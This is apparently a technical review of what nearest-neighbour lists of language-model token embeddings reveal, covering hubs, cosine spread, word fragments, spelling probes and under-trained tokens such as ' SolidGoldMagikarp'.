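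The targeted turns removed 92 per cent of the links, reducing the average from 2.62 to 0.20 per token, while the random turns removed 9 per cent. On two prompts, Hu could not distinguish the two versions by how repetitive their text was, how often consecutive tokens had a link in the original network, how concentrated the tokens were in that network, or how deep in the model each prediction settled. The model stayed fluent too, so these properties do not seem to depend on the links. However, two prompts is a small sample, and none of these measures shows whether the text is correct.

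The turn is about as large as the one distillation caused in Llama's rows, which had an average cosine of 0.988 with the originals. Yet the Llama pair's networks remained similar. The direction in which the rows move mostly determines how many links survive.

### Word forms and related words

Guha looked for tokens that are the single nearest neighbour of many others, typically more than ten. Guha reports that these tokens are at the centre of clusters of word forms, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". By the definition above, they are small hubs in lists of length one. They can be ordinary words with many variants, whereas the hubs that Nielsen and colleagues found appear in hundreds or thousands of lists and are mostly junk.

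Pairs related in meaning but not in spelling, such as "cat" and "dog", had less similar embeddings. Guha suggests that forms of one word lean directly towards each other, while "cat" and "dog" each lean towards a common direction, such as one for "animal". This would lower their cosine. If two vectors each have a cosine of 0.5 with a common direction and have nothing else in common, their cosine with each other is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

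Guha calls this distinction speculative, and the examples do not test it. A simpler explanation is that " Cat" and " cat" share more contexts than " cat" and " dog", so their rows receive more similar updates during training. This does not require a separate direction for animals, although one could also exist.

### The king and queen test

A well-known test for word vectors subtracts "man" from "king", adds "woman" and looks for "queen" near the result. Guha tried this with a language model's token vectors, leaving out all tokens that contained "king", "woman" or "women". The 40 nearest remaining tokens included "queen" and "girl", but "queen" was not first. He attributes its lower rank to the imprecision of vector arithmetic and takes the presence of both words as support for the idea that models store meanings as directions.

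The test is weaker than it looks, because "queen" and "girl" could both appear among the nearest neighbours even if subtracting "man" had not worked. Suppose the vectors for "king", "man" and "woman" have equal lengths and are nearly at right angles. The result of the arithmetic then has a cosine of about 0.58 with both "king" and "woman", so it is close to the neighbours of both. "Queen" could appear because it is similar to "king", and "girl" because it is similar to "woman".

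"Queen" is unlikely to rank in the top 40 of tens of thousands of tokens by luck, so the result does show that the word is related to those in the sum. The result would show that the vectors encode the analogy only if "queen" ranked higher after the full calculation than for "king" alone or for "king" plus "woman".

### How widely the cosines spread

Guha also computed the cosines between all pairs of tokens in each of the 45 models and took their mean plus two standard deviations. The result was below 0.1 in 31 models and above 0.2 in the other 14, nearly all of which are tied. The table compares some of them with random vectors, for which the same calculation gives 2/√d.

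| Model | Numbers per vector | Matrices | Mean plus two standard deviations | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2,560 | one | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | two | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | two | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | one | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4,608 | one | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 2,880 | two | 0.28 | 0.04 |

In the Qwen3 models, tying the input and output embeddings seems to matter more than the number of dimensions. The 30B model's vectors have fewer dimensions than the 4B model's, but it learns separate input and output matrices and its cosines spread much less. Tying cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemma 2 27B is tied but belongs to the first group, and gpt-oss-20B is untied but belongs to the second. Guha leaves the cause open.

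A high value can come from a large shared offset or from cosines that vary widely around their mean. For Llama 3.1 8B, Guha's value is 0.055 and the mean that Jia and colleagues measured is 0.016. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.020, only slightly more than the 0.016 of random vectors. For gpt-oss-120B, Guha's value is 0.23 and the mean in *Kronecker Embeddings* is 0.05, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.09, nearly five times that of random vectors. Most of this model's excess over random vectors therefore comes from the spread of the cosines rather than a shared offset, so centring would remove little of it. If gpt-oss-20B is similar, this would help explain why it was the outlier in Hu's study, where more than 99 per cent of its tokens remained in one cluster up to a threshold of about 0.4.

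Guha also interprets the result as the boundary between accidental and meaningful similarity, and as a measure of how much unrelated directions can overlap in a model. On this view, token vectors in the first group of models are nearly at right angles because this leaves room for many other learned features. Guha calls the boundary a heuristic and its extension to features a hypothesis.

The boundary of two standard deviations above the mean is too low for reading neighbour lists. On a bell curve, about 2.3 per cent of values lie above it, which in Llama 3.1 8B would give every token nearly 3,000 "meaningful" neighbours. Guha's boundary for this model, 0.055, is even below the model's chance level of 0.08.

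Guha compared each token's input row with its output row in several untied models and found the two largely at right angles. He concludes that the layers move a token's representation from an input space to a separate output space. The result at least means that a token's input row does not by itself raise the score for repeating that token, which makes sense because text seldom repeats a token immediately.

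The two matrices can still give a token similar neighbours, because rotating all the rows of one matrix would not change its lists.

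## Why the neighbours of word fragments are hard to interpret

Hu tried two filters, removing punctuation and merging surface variants, but neither removes word fragments such as "oit". Some of the small clusters that remained may therefore be groups of fragments. To interpret a fragment, whether in such a group or in a neighbour list, we need to know which words contain it, which tokens appear next to it in those words, and which words the vocabulary lacks.

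### Kinds of fragment

Vocabulary entries made of letters fall roughly into four kinds:

| Kind of token | Examples | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole word | " police", " football" | On its own |
| Word opening | " immedi", " somew", " libert" | At the start of one word or a small family, such as "liberty" and "libertine" |
| Ending | "ity", "ing", "ed" | At the end of many words, often with a grammatical role |
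| Short piece | "re", "d", "oit" | In up to hundreds of words with nothing else in common |

The three openings are examples from *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025), which studies how models spell their own tokens. The paper collects every token from four vocabularies that consists of a leading space followed by at least five lowercase letters and nothing else. These tokens make up between 12 and 19 per cent of each vocabulary. Most of them look like words, but " immedi" and " somew" also meet the criteria, so a token's form is not enough to tell whether it is a word.

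A token can be both a whole word and a word fragment. In *What do tokens know about their characters*, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) report that the GPT tokenizer keeps " dictionary", with a leading space, as one token but splits " dictionaries" into " diction" and "aries". The token " diction" therefore has the same vector when it is a whole word in a text about pronunciation and when it is the first part of " dictionaries".

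Fragments that begin words can also mislead readers about which words they come from. When a longer token covers a word, the tokenizer uses that token. If " liberty" and " libertarian" each have their own token, " libert" occurs only in rarer words such as "libertine". Its vector would then reflect "libertine" more than "liberty", although most people who saw " libert" in a list would guess the opposite.

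### Published lists for words and fragments

Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026) trained five small BERT models on English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of only 4,096 tokens, to compare them with models of DNA. Their paper, *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*, prints neighbour lists for five whole words. *Language-Independent Tokenisation Rivals Language-Specific Tokenisation for Word Similarity Prediction* has lists for word endings, taken from GloVe vectors that Bollegala, Kiryo and colleagues (2020) trained on Wikipedia text cut into word pieces. The table adds two lists from the sample that Lee and colleagues drew from GPT-2 medium.

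| Token | Vectors | Some of its nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| "France" | BERT | Spain, Italy, Paris, Germany |
| "football" | BERT | baseball, basketball, hockey, occer |
| "computer" | BERT | technology, video, tware, data |
| "East" | GPT-2 medium | Eastern, West, Northeast, heast |
| "ussed" | GPT-2 medium | uss, ussions, mathemat, acebook |
| "ing" | GloVe | ed, utiliz, consolidat, thereby |
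| "ed" | GloVe | ing, aggravat, dispos, encas |

The whole words have sensible neighbours, even when those neighbours are fragments. "occer" is "soccer" without its first letter, "tware" is the end of "software", and "heast" is the end of "Northeast" and "Southeast". Each fragment belongs to one word or to two closely related ones, so it can stand in for a word. The mT5 lists contain similar cases, such as "enggunakan" among the neighbours of the Malay "miliki" ("possess"). It is presumably "menggunakan" ("to use") without its first letter.

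The nearest neighbour of "ing" is "ed", with a cosine of 0.61, well ahead of " utiliz" at 0.42. The two endings attach to the same verbs, and one can often replace the other. But most of the other neighbours are verb stems that take the ending, and " thereby" and " without" are words that often come before an "-ing" form. The list mixes tokens that can replace "ing" with tokens that occur near it. GloVe learns from counts of which tokens occur within a set distance of each other, here 15 tokens, so it would tend to place stems and endings close together. An untied language model is less likely to do so, because its rows depend on what tokens have in common rather than on whether they occur near each other.

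Some word fragments have interpretable neighbours. Endings with a regular grammatical role, for example, can have quite orderly lists. In the Turkish vectors that Bollegala and colleagues trained, the nearest neighbours of the present-tense ending "iyor" are "iyordu" (0.75) and the negative form "miyor" (0.57). The nearest neighbour of the Japanese verb ending "masu" is its past tense, "mashita" (0.83).

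Some neighbours of "ussed" and "oit" in GPT-2 medium also appear in lists for unrelated tokens. Lee and colleagues print selected neighbours for fourteen tokens, and "mathemat" appears for "acial", "ussed" and "oit". "theless" appears for "But", "conspiring" and "oit". It is the end of "nevertheless", so it suits "But", but it has no visible connection to the other two. These pieces are probably hubs, like the fragments "neighb" and "disappe" in Pythia, though fourteen lists are too few to establish this.

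### One vector for many words

A simple averaging model shows why "occer" has a clear meaning and "oit" does not. Suppose that a piece occurs in three unrelated words, and that each word pulls the piece's vector in its own direction in proportion to how often the piece occurs in it. This is an illustration and not a measurement of any real model. If the three directions are at right angles and the shares are 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the vector is

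piece = 0.5 · word₁ + 0.3 · word₂ + 0.2 · word₃

Its length is √(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. Dividing each share by this length gives cosines of 0.81, 0.49 and 0.32 with the three directions.

The piece is less close to each word's relatives than to the word itself. If a token has a cosine of 0.6 with the first word and no relation to the other two, its cosine with the piece is 0.81 × 0.6, or 0.49. A token related in the same way to the third word has a cosine of only 0.19 with the piece. The piece's list would mostly contain relatives of the first word and perhaps a few of the second, so a reader could easily miss the third.

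A piece that occurs equally often in n unrelated words has a cosine of 1/√n with each, so the cosines shrink as n grows. At about 35 words, the cosine falls to 0.17, which is the highest cosine expected by chance between the piece and any unrelated token in a model as wide as GPT-2 small. For Llama 3.1 8B, where that chance level is 0.08, it takes about 156 words. Beyond that point, the words that contain the piece are no closer to it than the closest unrelated token, so its list can look random even if training worked perfectly. Short pieces that occur in hundreds of words are past that point.

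In the averaging model, the reliability of a token's neighbour list depends on how concentrated the token's uses are. A piece that occurs in only one word has a cosine of 1 with that word's direction, which fits the position of "occer" near "football" in a vocabulary that probably has no token for "soccer". The embedding of a whole word with several unrelated senses, such as " bank", is also an average. Whether a token is a word or a fragment is therefore only a rough guide to whether its list is reliable.

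The update rules described earlier depend on the tokens around a fragment and not directly on the meaning of the word it is in, so training is not plain averaging. This makes little difference to a fragment that ends a word, because the tokens after it are the ones that would follow the whole word. It matters more for a fragment that begins a word, because the tokens right after it are the rest of that word.

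### Openings and their completions

The token after a word's first fragment is usually the piece that completes the word. In an untied model, two first fragments with the same completion should therefore have similar rows in the input embedding matrix, even if the finished words are unrelated.

Suppose that a tokenizer splits " bursaries" into " burs" and "aries", just as the GPT tokenizer splits " dictionaries". With made-up frequencies, the next-token distributions might look like this:

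| Token | Next tokens | Cosine with the distribution of " diction" |
|---|---|---|
| " diction" | "aries" 90%, " and" 10% | 1 |
| " burs" | "aries" 90%, " for" 10% | 0.99 |
| " lexicon" | " and" 50%, " of" 50% | 0.08 |

By this measure, " diction" is almost identical to " burs" and nearly unrelated to " lexicon", although a lexicon is a kind of dictionary. Fragments that begin different words can therefore form a tight cluster that reflects only how the tokenizer splits words.

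The best direct evidence that shared next tokens can make tokens neighbours is the cluster of denominators, "/a" to "/d", which Yao and Xu traced to this cause. But mathematical notation is much more regular than English, so we can't infer from this cluster how strong the effect is for " diction".

Two things should bring the fragment " diction" (as in "dictionary") closer to " lexicon". First, tokens further on in the text also affect a token's input row, and texts about dictionaries and lexicons both soon mention words and definitions. Second, output rows depend on what comes before a token, and both " diction" and " lexicon" can follow " online" or " the". Output lists, and lists from tied models, should therefore work better than input lists for fragments that begin words.

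For endings, the reverse is true. What comes after "occer" is much the same as what comes after " football", but what comes before it is just an "s". In an output list, an ending should therefore be close to other endings that complete the same opening. This may explain why the neighbours of "acial" in GPT-2 medium, a tied model, include "acebook", "aces" and "acist". Adding an "f" or "F" makes "facial", "Facebook" and "faces", and adding an "r" makes "racial", "races" and "racist". The four pieces can follow the same letters, which is enough to give them similar output rows without any similarity in meaning. Lee and colleagues did not test where the resemblance comes from, so this is only a plausible reading of one list.

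### Words that have no token

If the tokenizer splits a word, the word has no row in the embedding matrix and cannot appear in any neighbour list. Someone who looked for "soccer" among the neighbours of "football" in the small BERT model would not find it, and might conclude that the model had missed an obvious relation. That would be wrong, because the list contains the fragment "occer". Other fragments are harder to recognise. The word "dictionaries" is split into " diction" and "aries", and neither would make a reader think of a dictionary.

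The number of words that can appear in a list depends on the model's vocabulary. Hiraoka and Inui's rule, which selects lowercase tokens of five or more letters with a leading space, matches 47,833 tokens in Gemma 7B, 19,724 in Llama 3 8B and 6,130 in Amber, an open model with a vocabulary of 32,000. These counts include fragments, so they are upper limits on the number of whole words of this form. A word can appear in Gemma's lists but not in Amber's simply because Amber's vocabulary is smaller.

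Wen-Yi and Mimno looked up the vocabularies of two multilingual models in a set of multilingual dictionaries and found 39.9 per cent of mT5's tokens and 47.8 per cent of XLM-R's. A neighbour in these models is therefore quite likely to be something other than a dictionary word. The tokens they didn't find would include names, numbers, punctuation marks and words from languages the dictionaries don't cover, as well as fragments. The figures don't include the share of dictionary words that have a token, which one would need to know to interpret a word's absence from a neighbour list.

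A split word can be included by building a vector for it from its pieces. Bollegala and colleagues added up the vectors of the pieces, giving less weight to common ones, then removed the direction along which the resulting vectors varied most. They compared the cosines with human ratings of word pairs, using a score that combines two kinds of correlation and has a maximum of 100. For English, vectors built from a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces scored 66.7, and vectors for 50,000 whole words scored 55.0. The whole-word table presumably did badly because many test words had no vector. With room for 10 million whole words, it scored 71.5.

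Adding up the vectors of a word's pieces works fairly well for GloVe, where each vector has to hold all the information about its piece. In a language model, the layers can combine several pieces to identify the word, so the static vectors may contain less of the word's meaning and adding them may work less well. Bollegala and colleagues also warn that the method becomes difficult when a word breaks into many small pieces, some too short to retain any of its meaning.

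### Whether shared letters show knowledge of spelling

Many neighbours share letters with the token at the head of the list, as with "racial" and "acial", or "Z" and "zipper". A model receives only each token's ID number, never its letters, so it would be surprising if this overlap meant that the vectors record spelling.

In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) tested whether a token's static vector encodes its spelling. They trained a small network, SpellingBee, on 32,000 tokens to write out each token's letters from its vector alone, then tested it on 1,000 others. It spelled 32.9 per cent of the test tokens without a mistake with vectors from GPT-2 medium, and none with random vectors.

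However, the network could have succeeded by recognising tokens similar to those in its training data. If it has learned to spell "dog" from its vector, it can guess most of the letters of "dogs", which has a similar vector. Itzhak and Levy therefore repeated the test after removing each test token's 20 nearest neighbours from the training data. In a stricter version, they also removed all tokens with the same dictionary form, such as "diver" when the test token was "diving". RoBERTa in the table is the same type of model as BERT.

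| Training data for the probe | GPT-2 medium, all tokens | RoBERTa-large, all tokens | RoBERTa-base, whole words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 32.9% | 31.8% | 43.0% |
| Without the 20 nearest neighbours | 17.9% | 18.2% | 9.6% |
| Also without other forms of the word | 16.5% | 17.7% | 9.9% |

With the neighbours removed, the probe lost almost half of its correct spellings in the first two columns and more than three quarters of them for whole words. Removing other forms of the word as well made little further difference, which suggests that most of these forms were already among the 20 nearest neighbours. Much of what looks like information about spelling is therefore information about which word family a token belongs to. This fits the clusters of word forms that Guha found.

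Some information about letters remains after the filtering, and the probe may understate how much. Itzhak and Levy also tested CharacterBERT, which computes each word's vector from its letters, yet the probe spelled only 12.9 per cent of whole words once they had removed the neighbours. A low score therefore does not prove that a vector lacks information about letters.

Kaushal and Mahowald set their classifiers an easier task, which was to predict whether a token contains a given letter. They kept all forms of a word together in either the training or the test data. They measured performance with F1, which penalises both missed letters and false alarms. Classifiers using vectors from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, scored 93.7, those using GPT-2 vectors scored 84.3, and those using random vectors scored about 50.

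Grammar explains part of this. About 12 per cent of American English words contain a "y", but 85 per cent of adverbs do. The classifier for "y" was most confident about "lly", " selectively", " subtly" and " mechanically". A classifier given only a token's likely part of speech and type of name scored 61.2, above its random control at 49.7 but far below the classifier given the full GPT-J vectors. So adverbs can be neighbours because they occur in the same places in a sentence, and they share "-ly" because English marks adverbs that way.

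Kaushal and Mahowald suggest that the tokenizer is another source of spelling information. They estimated that, in a sample of the Pile, a long word such as "dictionary" appears in over 200 different splits, counting its various forms and misspellings. A model that has some record of spelling can relate these splits to each other without learning every pair separately. To test this, they trained simple word2vec-style vectors on text in which they split some words at random. Splitting 5 per cent of the words raised the letter score from 63.2 to 66.0, a small gain but consistent across random seeds. Splitting half of them instead lowered the score to 62.3, probably because each token then occurred too seldom in the small training text.

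Hiraoka and Inui instead trained a separate classifier to identify the letter in each of a token's first five positions, using static vectors from four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. For Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the classifiers identified the first letter of more than 80 per cent of the test tokens, but accuracy fell with each later position. For Amber, accuracy was much lower even for the first letter. The tokens were split at random, so related words could appear in both the training and test sets, and some of this accuracy could again come from those relatives. Training on the vector for " liberties", for example, might help a classifier to identify the first letters of " liberty".

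Their classifiers also had to be non-linear, because linear ones could not extract the letters. A linear classifier looks for a direction along which tokens with a certain letter differ from the rest, and such a direction would also raise the cosines between those tokens. If no usable direction exists, a shared letter probably adds little to the cosine by itself. When tokens with similar spelling are close neighbours in these models, it is more likely because they share a word family, a grammatical role or a set of surrounding tokens.

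The models can nevertheless spell. Given three examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4 per cent of its tokens correctly, and Amber spelled 58.9 per cent correctly. Hiraoka and Inui applied their classifiers to the hidden states during this task and found that accuracy for the later letters rose sharply at a certain depth, which in Llama was a little under halfway through the model. A model can therefore produce spellings that are hard to recover from its static vectors, so a neighbour list without similarly spelled tokens is not evidence that the model cannot spell.

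Results conflict on whether models benefit from having more information about letters in their token vectors. Itzhak and Levy trained the embedding matrix of a RoBERTa-large model to spell before the main training began. After 1,000 steps of main training, the model's loss on held-out text was within 0.01 of an ordinary model's. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that adding character information to the token embeddings consistently improved models of different sizes, mostly on benchmarks with no obvious link to spelling. But Itzhak and Levy changed only the starting values of the embeddings, which later training could overwrite. If the newer result holds up, ordinary token vectors lack some information about letters that the model could use.

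### What filtering hides

The simplest remedy for fragments is to keep only dictionary words with a leading space. This makes lists much easier to read, but it still keeps some fragments, such as " diction", which is a word even if most of its occurrences come from "dictionaries". It also removes useful tokens, such as "occer" and "tware", which are the only trace of "soccer" and "software" in the small BERT model. Many names are lost too, including, in GPT-2 medium, the car makers that make the list for "Nissan" so coherent. The rule does not work at all for languages such as Japanese that do not put spaces between words.

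Filtering also extends a list further down the full ranking. Hiraoka and Inui's rule keeps about 15 per cent of Llama 3 8B's vocabulary. If the surviving tokens were spread evenly through the ranking, a list of ten would reach about the 65th neighbour. The true depth is probably less, because a word's close neighbours are more often words themselves. But a Llama 3.1 token has on average fewer than two neighbours with a cosine above 0.3, so a filter that removes even one of them replaces it with a much weaker neighbour. Filtering lowers the chance level only from 0.08 to 0.07. Printing the cosines and original ranks next to the words would show how far down the ranking the list goes.

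In *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024) examined which words lie close to "dignity", "fairness" and "well-being". They limited the candidates to words in an English dictionary and wrote each in four forms, with and without a capital and a leading space. They got a vector for each form from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, ranked the words by cosine similarity, and merged the variants so that each word appeared only once.

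This method gives every word a vector, even words that the tokenizer splits, because the embedding model processes the whole string. The resulting vectors are therefore not static token vectors. They are labelled "GPT-4" in the tables, but they come from a separate embedding model and provide no information about the rows of GPT-4's own matrix.

Even with the two filters, similar spelling can affect a list that contains no fragments. The neighbours of "dignity" begin with "decency", "honor" and "esteem", but those of "fairness" include "farness", with a cosine of 0.665, between "equitable" at 0.667 and "rightful" at 0.662. A dictionary filter cannot remove "farness" because it is in the dictionary.

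Merging also hides how many places the variants took up in the list. All four forms of "dignified" were among the 25 nearest neighbours of "dignity", but the printed table shows the word once. Khamassi and colleagues provide the complete lists in a supplement. Ignoring capitals can also combine different words, such as "Polish" and "polish" or "May" and "may". Researchers must also choose which form's vector represents the merged word. Khamassi and colleagues started from the form with a leading space, reasoning that it is the most common in text. The choice matters because "dignity" without the space consists of three tokens, "d", "ign" and "ity".

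A third remedy is to compare a token only with others that are about equally frequent, so that frequency cannot account for their similarity. This requires counting tokens rather than strings, because the letters "libert" occur in every instance of "liberty", but the token " libert" does not if " liberty" has its own token. The training text of most open models is not public, so the counts must come from other text. Matching can also hide real relations. For example, " the" and " a" are both very frequent and used in similar ways, but when every candidate is about equally frequent, a list cannot show that the model groups common function words together.

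Comparing a rare fragment only with tokens of similar frequency may not help at all. When longer tokens have almost entirely replaced a fragment that begins words, it receives few updates during training. Other tokens of the same frequency also receive few updates, so the comparison is between vectors that training has barely changed.

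## Under-trained tokens and the neighbours they produce

If a token rarely or never occurs in the training text, training may barely change its row. The row still has ten nearest neighbours, and the token can appear in other tokens' lists. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found such tokens by accident while grouping the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-J by meaning.

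Rumbelow and Watkins used k-means, a method that sorts vectors into a chosen number of clusters and represents each cluster by its centre, the average of its members. Many clusters held related tokens and reappeared in runs with different random starts. To label a cluster, they looked up the token nearest to its centre, but the same few strings kept coming up, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". These tokens were unrelated to the clusters and rarely belonged to them.

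### Near the mean in two models, far from it in a third

Rumbelow and Watkins first guessed that the odd tokens had the shortest vectors, which turned out to be wrong. Many of them were instead among the tokens closest to the mean of all rows. Their follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), gives straight-line distances from the mean for three models:

| Model | An odd token | Its distance from the mean | Average distance of all tokens |
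|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | " externalToEVA" | 1.53 | 3.39 |
| GPT-J | " SolidGoldMagikarp" | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 XL | " TheNitrome" | 3.32 | 1.84 |

The pattern is reversed in GPT-2 XL, where the tokens closest to the mean embedding are common ones such as " It" and " That", and the odd tokens are at the outer edge. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the models' starting values might explain the difference but did not test this.

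A token can be the nearest one to many cluster centres simply because it is near the mean. In GPT-J, a typical token lies 1.0 from the mean. If the members of a cluster have a cosine of 0.2 with each other after centring, the cluster's centre lies only √0.2 ≈ 0.45 from the mean, because averaging the members cancels most of their differences. The members lie √0.8 ≈ 0.89 from the centre, so a token at the mean is closer to the centre than a typical member is. Such a token can be the closest one to dozens of centres, even though k-means assigns it to only one cluster.

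Odd tokens also appear in lists ranked by cosine. Rumbelow and Watkins found many among the nearest neighbours of the fragment " newcom", then got similar lists for almost any token they tried. The offset shared by GPT-2 small's embeddings can produce this effect. If a token is only 1.53 from the mean, the offset makes up more of its vector, and its cosine with an unrelated chosen token rises from the usual 0.27 to about 0.41. It then ranks above any candidate whose cosine with the chosen token is below about 0.2 after centring. These tokens are hubs of the kind that Radovanović and colleagues described, and centring removes the increase in cosine that ranks them so high.

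However, centring does not separate the odd tokens from each other. In GPT-2 small, many of them form a tight clump, with short vectors of almost equal length and similar values of coordinate 138. They include unprintable bytes, pieces of web-page code and names from the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. Some point in nearly the same direction as "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", which has one of the longest vectors in the vocabulary. When their neighbours are ranked by dot product, "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" therefore comes first, ahead of the token the list is for.

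### How a row stays untrained

Tokens can be under-trained because developers may build the tokenizer from different text than they use to train the model. BPE counts how often a pair occurs, not how many documents it occurs in, so a string repeated many times on one page can become a single token. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several long tokens in the code model StarCoder2 to a single document that illustrated how long a Java variable name can be. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that GPT-2's odd tokens came from shop websites, Reddit threads and game logs that were left out of the more carefully selected training text. Ninety-nine of GPT-2's tokens never occur in OpenWebText, a public imitation of that training text.

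How training changes an absent token's row depends on the matrix. In the input matrix of an untied model, the row receives no gradient because the model never looks it up. It keeps its random starting value unless the developers use weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies the row by 0.99997, leaving about 5 per cent of its length after 100,000 steps.

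Shrinking a vector doesn't change its direction, so the row's cosines with the others stay at chance level. Its neighbour list by cosine is therefore random, and two absent tokens are no more likely to be neighbours than any other two. Straight-line distances do change. In a model where typical rows have length 1 and are nearly at right angles, unrelated tokens are about 1.41 apart, but each is only about 1 away from a row that has shrunk to almost nothing. The shrunken rows are even closer to each other. Shrinkage may explain why 28 odd tokens in GPT-J lie between 0.062 and 0.064 from the mean, since rows close to zero would all be about as far from the mean as the mean is from zero.

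In the output matrix, by contrast, every training step pushes the row of a token absent from the training text away from the current hidden state. Suppose two absent tokens start at (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1), which point in opposite directions. The model gives both nearly the same tiny probability, so they receive nearly the same pushes. If the pushes add up to (−0.6, −0.4), the rows end at (−0.5, −0.5) and (−0.7, −0.3), and their cosine rises from −1 to 0.93. The tokens become close neighbours only because neither occurs in the text.

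In a tied model, the single matrix gets these output pushes and no input gradient for such tokens, which would explain the clump in GPT-2 small. Land and Bartolo call the account of the output rows a working hypothesis, but it fits later measurements by others. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, found an extreme case in MiniCPM5-2B, an untied model with 478 reserved placeholder tokens. All 478 have the same output row, so their cosine similarity with each other is 1. Their input rows are all zeros, so cosine similarity is undefined for them.

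### Finding under-trained tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo turned this account into a search method and applied it to 24 open models. For untied models, they ranked tokens by the length of their input rows, because rows that training never touched should be short. For tied models, they first collected some tokens that were certainly unused, such as placeholders, and averaged their rows to get a reference vector u. They then ranked every token t by its cosine distance from that vector:

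distance(t) = 1 − cos(row of t, u)

Tokens with the smallest distances point most nearly in the direction that the unused rows share. The two rankings give only candidates, so Land and Bartolo checked the top 2 per cent with prompts that repeated a token in a way that should make the model very likely to produce it again. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1 per cent in every prompt.

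The confirmed tokens typically made up 5 to 50 per cent of the candidates, or 0.1 to 1 per cent of the vocabulary. The results for eight of the models show how much this varies:

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 | 0.35% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
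| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.6% |

The first four rows support the idea that under-trained tokens result from a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. GPT-NeoX's developers used the Pile for both, and the model has only ten confirmed tokens. OLMo uses the same tokenizer with different training text and has 178. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is confirmed in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. However, these models also differ in other ways, and the counts for the two Gemma models, which share a tokenizer, differ fourfold for other reasons.

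OLMo's training text is public, so Land and Bartolo could also compare their rankings with how often each token occurs in it. The correlation was strong across the whole range of frequencies, not just among the rarest tokens. When they prompted the model with all 49,575 testable tokens instead of the top 2 per cent, they confirmed 191 as under-trained, only slightly more than before. The cut-off probably missed more in Qwen1.5 32B, where 83 per cent of the candidates failed the check.

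These counts also leave out many untrained rows that could still appear in a neighbour list. Land and Bartolo excluded tokens that the tokenizer never produces from ordinary text, because they could not put those tokens into a prompt. The Command R models have over 1,400 such emoji tokens, all with rows that look untrained. Jamba has six confirmed under-trained tokens but 1,542 untrained special tokens.

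### Steps towards longer tokens

A token can also be missing from the training text even though its letter sequence is common there. This happens to some of the intermediate merge steps that BPE keeps in the vocabulary. GPT-2's " TheNitrome" is a step towards " TheNitromeFan", and Llama 2's " gepublic" is a step towards the Dutch word " gepubliceerd" ("published"). Rumbelow and Watkins found families of such steps, including one that runs from "oreAnd" through "oreAndOnline" and "InstoreAndOnline" to "BuyableInstoreAndOnline".

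Token numbers can reveal these steps without inspecting the weights, because BPE usually numbers entries in the order it creates them. When it created " TheNitrome", "Fan" almost always came next in the text, so the pair was nearly as frequent as " TheNitrome" itself and became the next merge. " TheNitrome" is therefore token 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is token 42,090. A step that also occurs in other words tends to have a much lower number than the longer token. The clue is not reliable, because "GoldMagikarp" and " SolidGoldMagikarp" are more than 1,200 places apart.

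Developers can't simply delete the intermediate tokens that a tokenizer uses to build longer ones. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried removing the merge rules that produce tokens a model handles badly. One such token in Qwen3.8-27B is "rastructure", which the tokenizer needs to build "Infrastructure". Without the rule, "Infrastructure" splits into three tokens, and the model fails on it. Across the vocabulary, the share of failing tokens rose from 11.9 to 12.7 per cent. Intermediate tokens therefore stay in the vocabulary, and anyone who doesn't want them in a neighbour list has to filter them out.

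### How common they are in recent models

Later tests use such different definitions that the shares they report range from about 4 to almost 20 per cent of the vocabulary. One of the first, *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (January 2025), tested whether DeepSeek-V3 could repeat each of 70,698 tokens. These were left from a vocabulary of 128,000 after removing most of the Chinese tokens and others with unusual characters. Many failures were fragments, such as "CHANTABILITY", which the model repeated as "MERCHANTABILITY". Perhaps a hundred came from Cebuano and other languages, mostly of the Philippines. The post doesn't give the total number of such tokens, so their share of the vocabulary can't be calculated from it.

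*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) scores tokens from the output weights alone and puts about 6,000 tokens of Qwen2.5-1.5B, or 3.9 per cent of the vocabulary, below its threshold for under-trained tokens. A large group of them, including many Thai and Arabic tokens, has virtually the same minimum score, as one would expect if their rows all received the same updates in training. But the threshold is statistical, and a low score doesn't prove that the model fails on the token.

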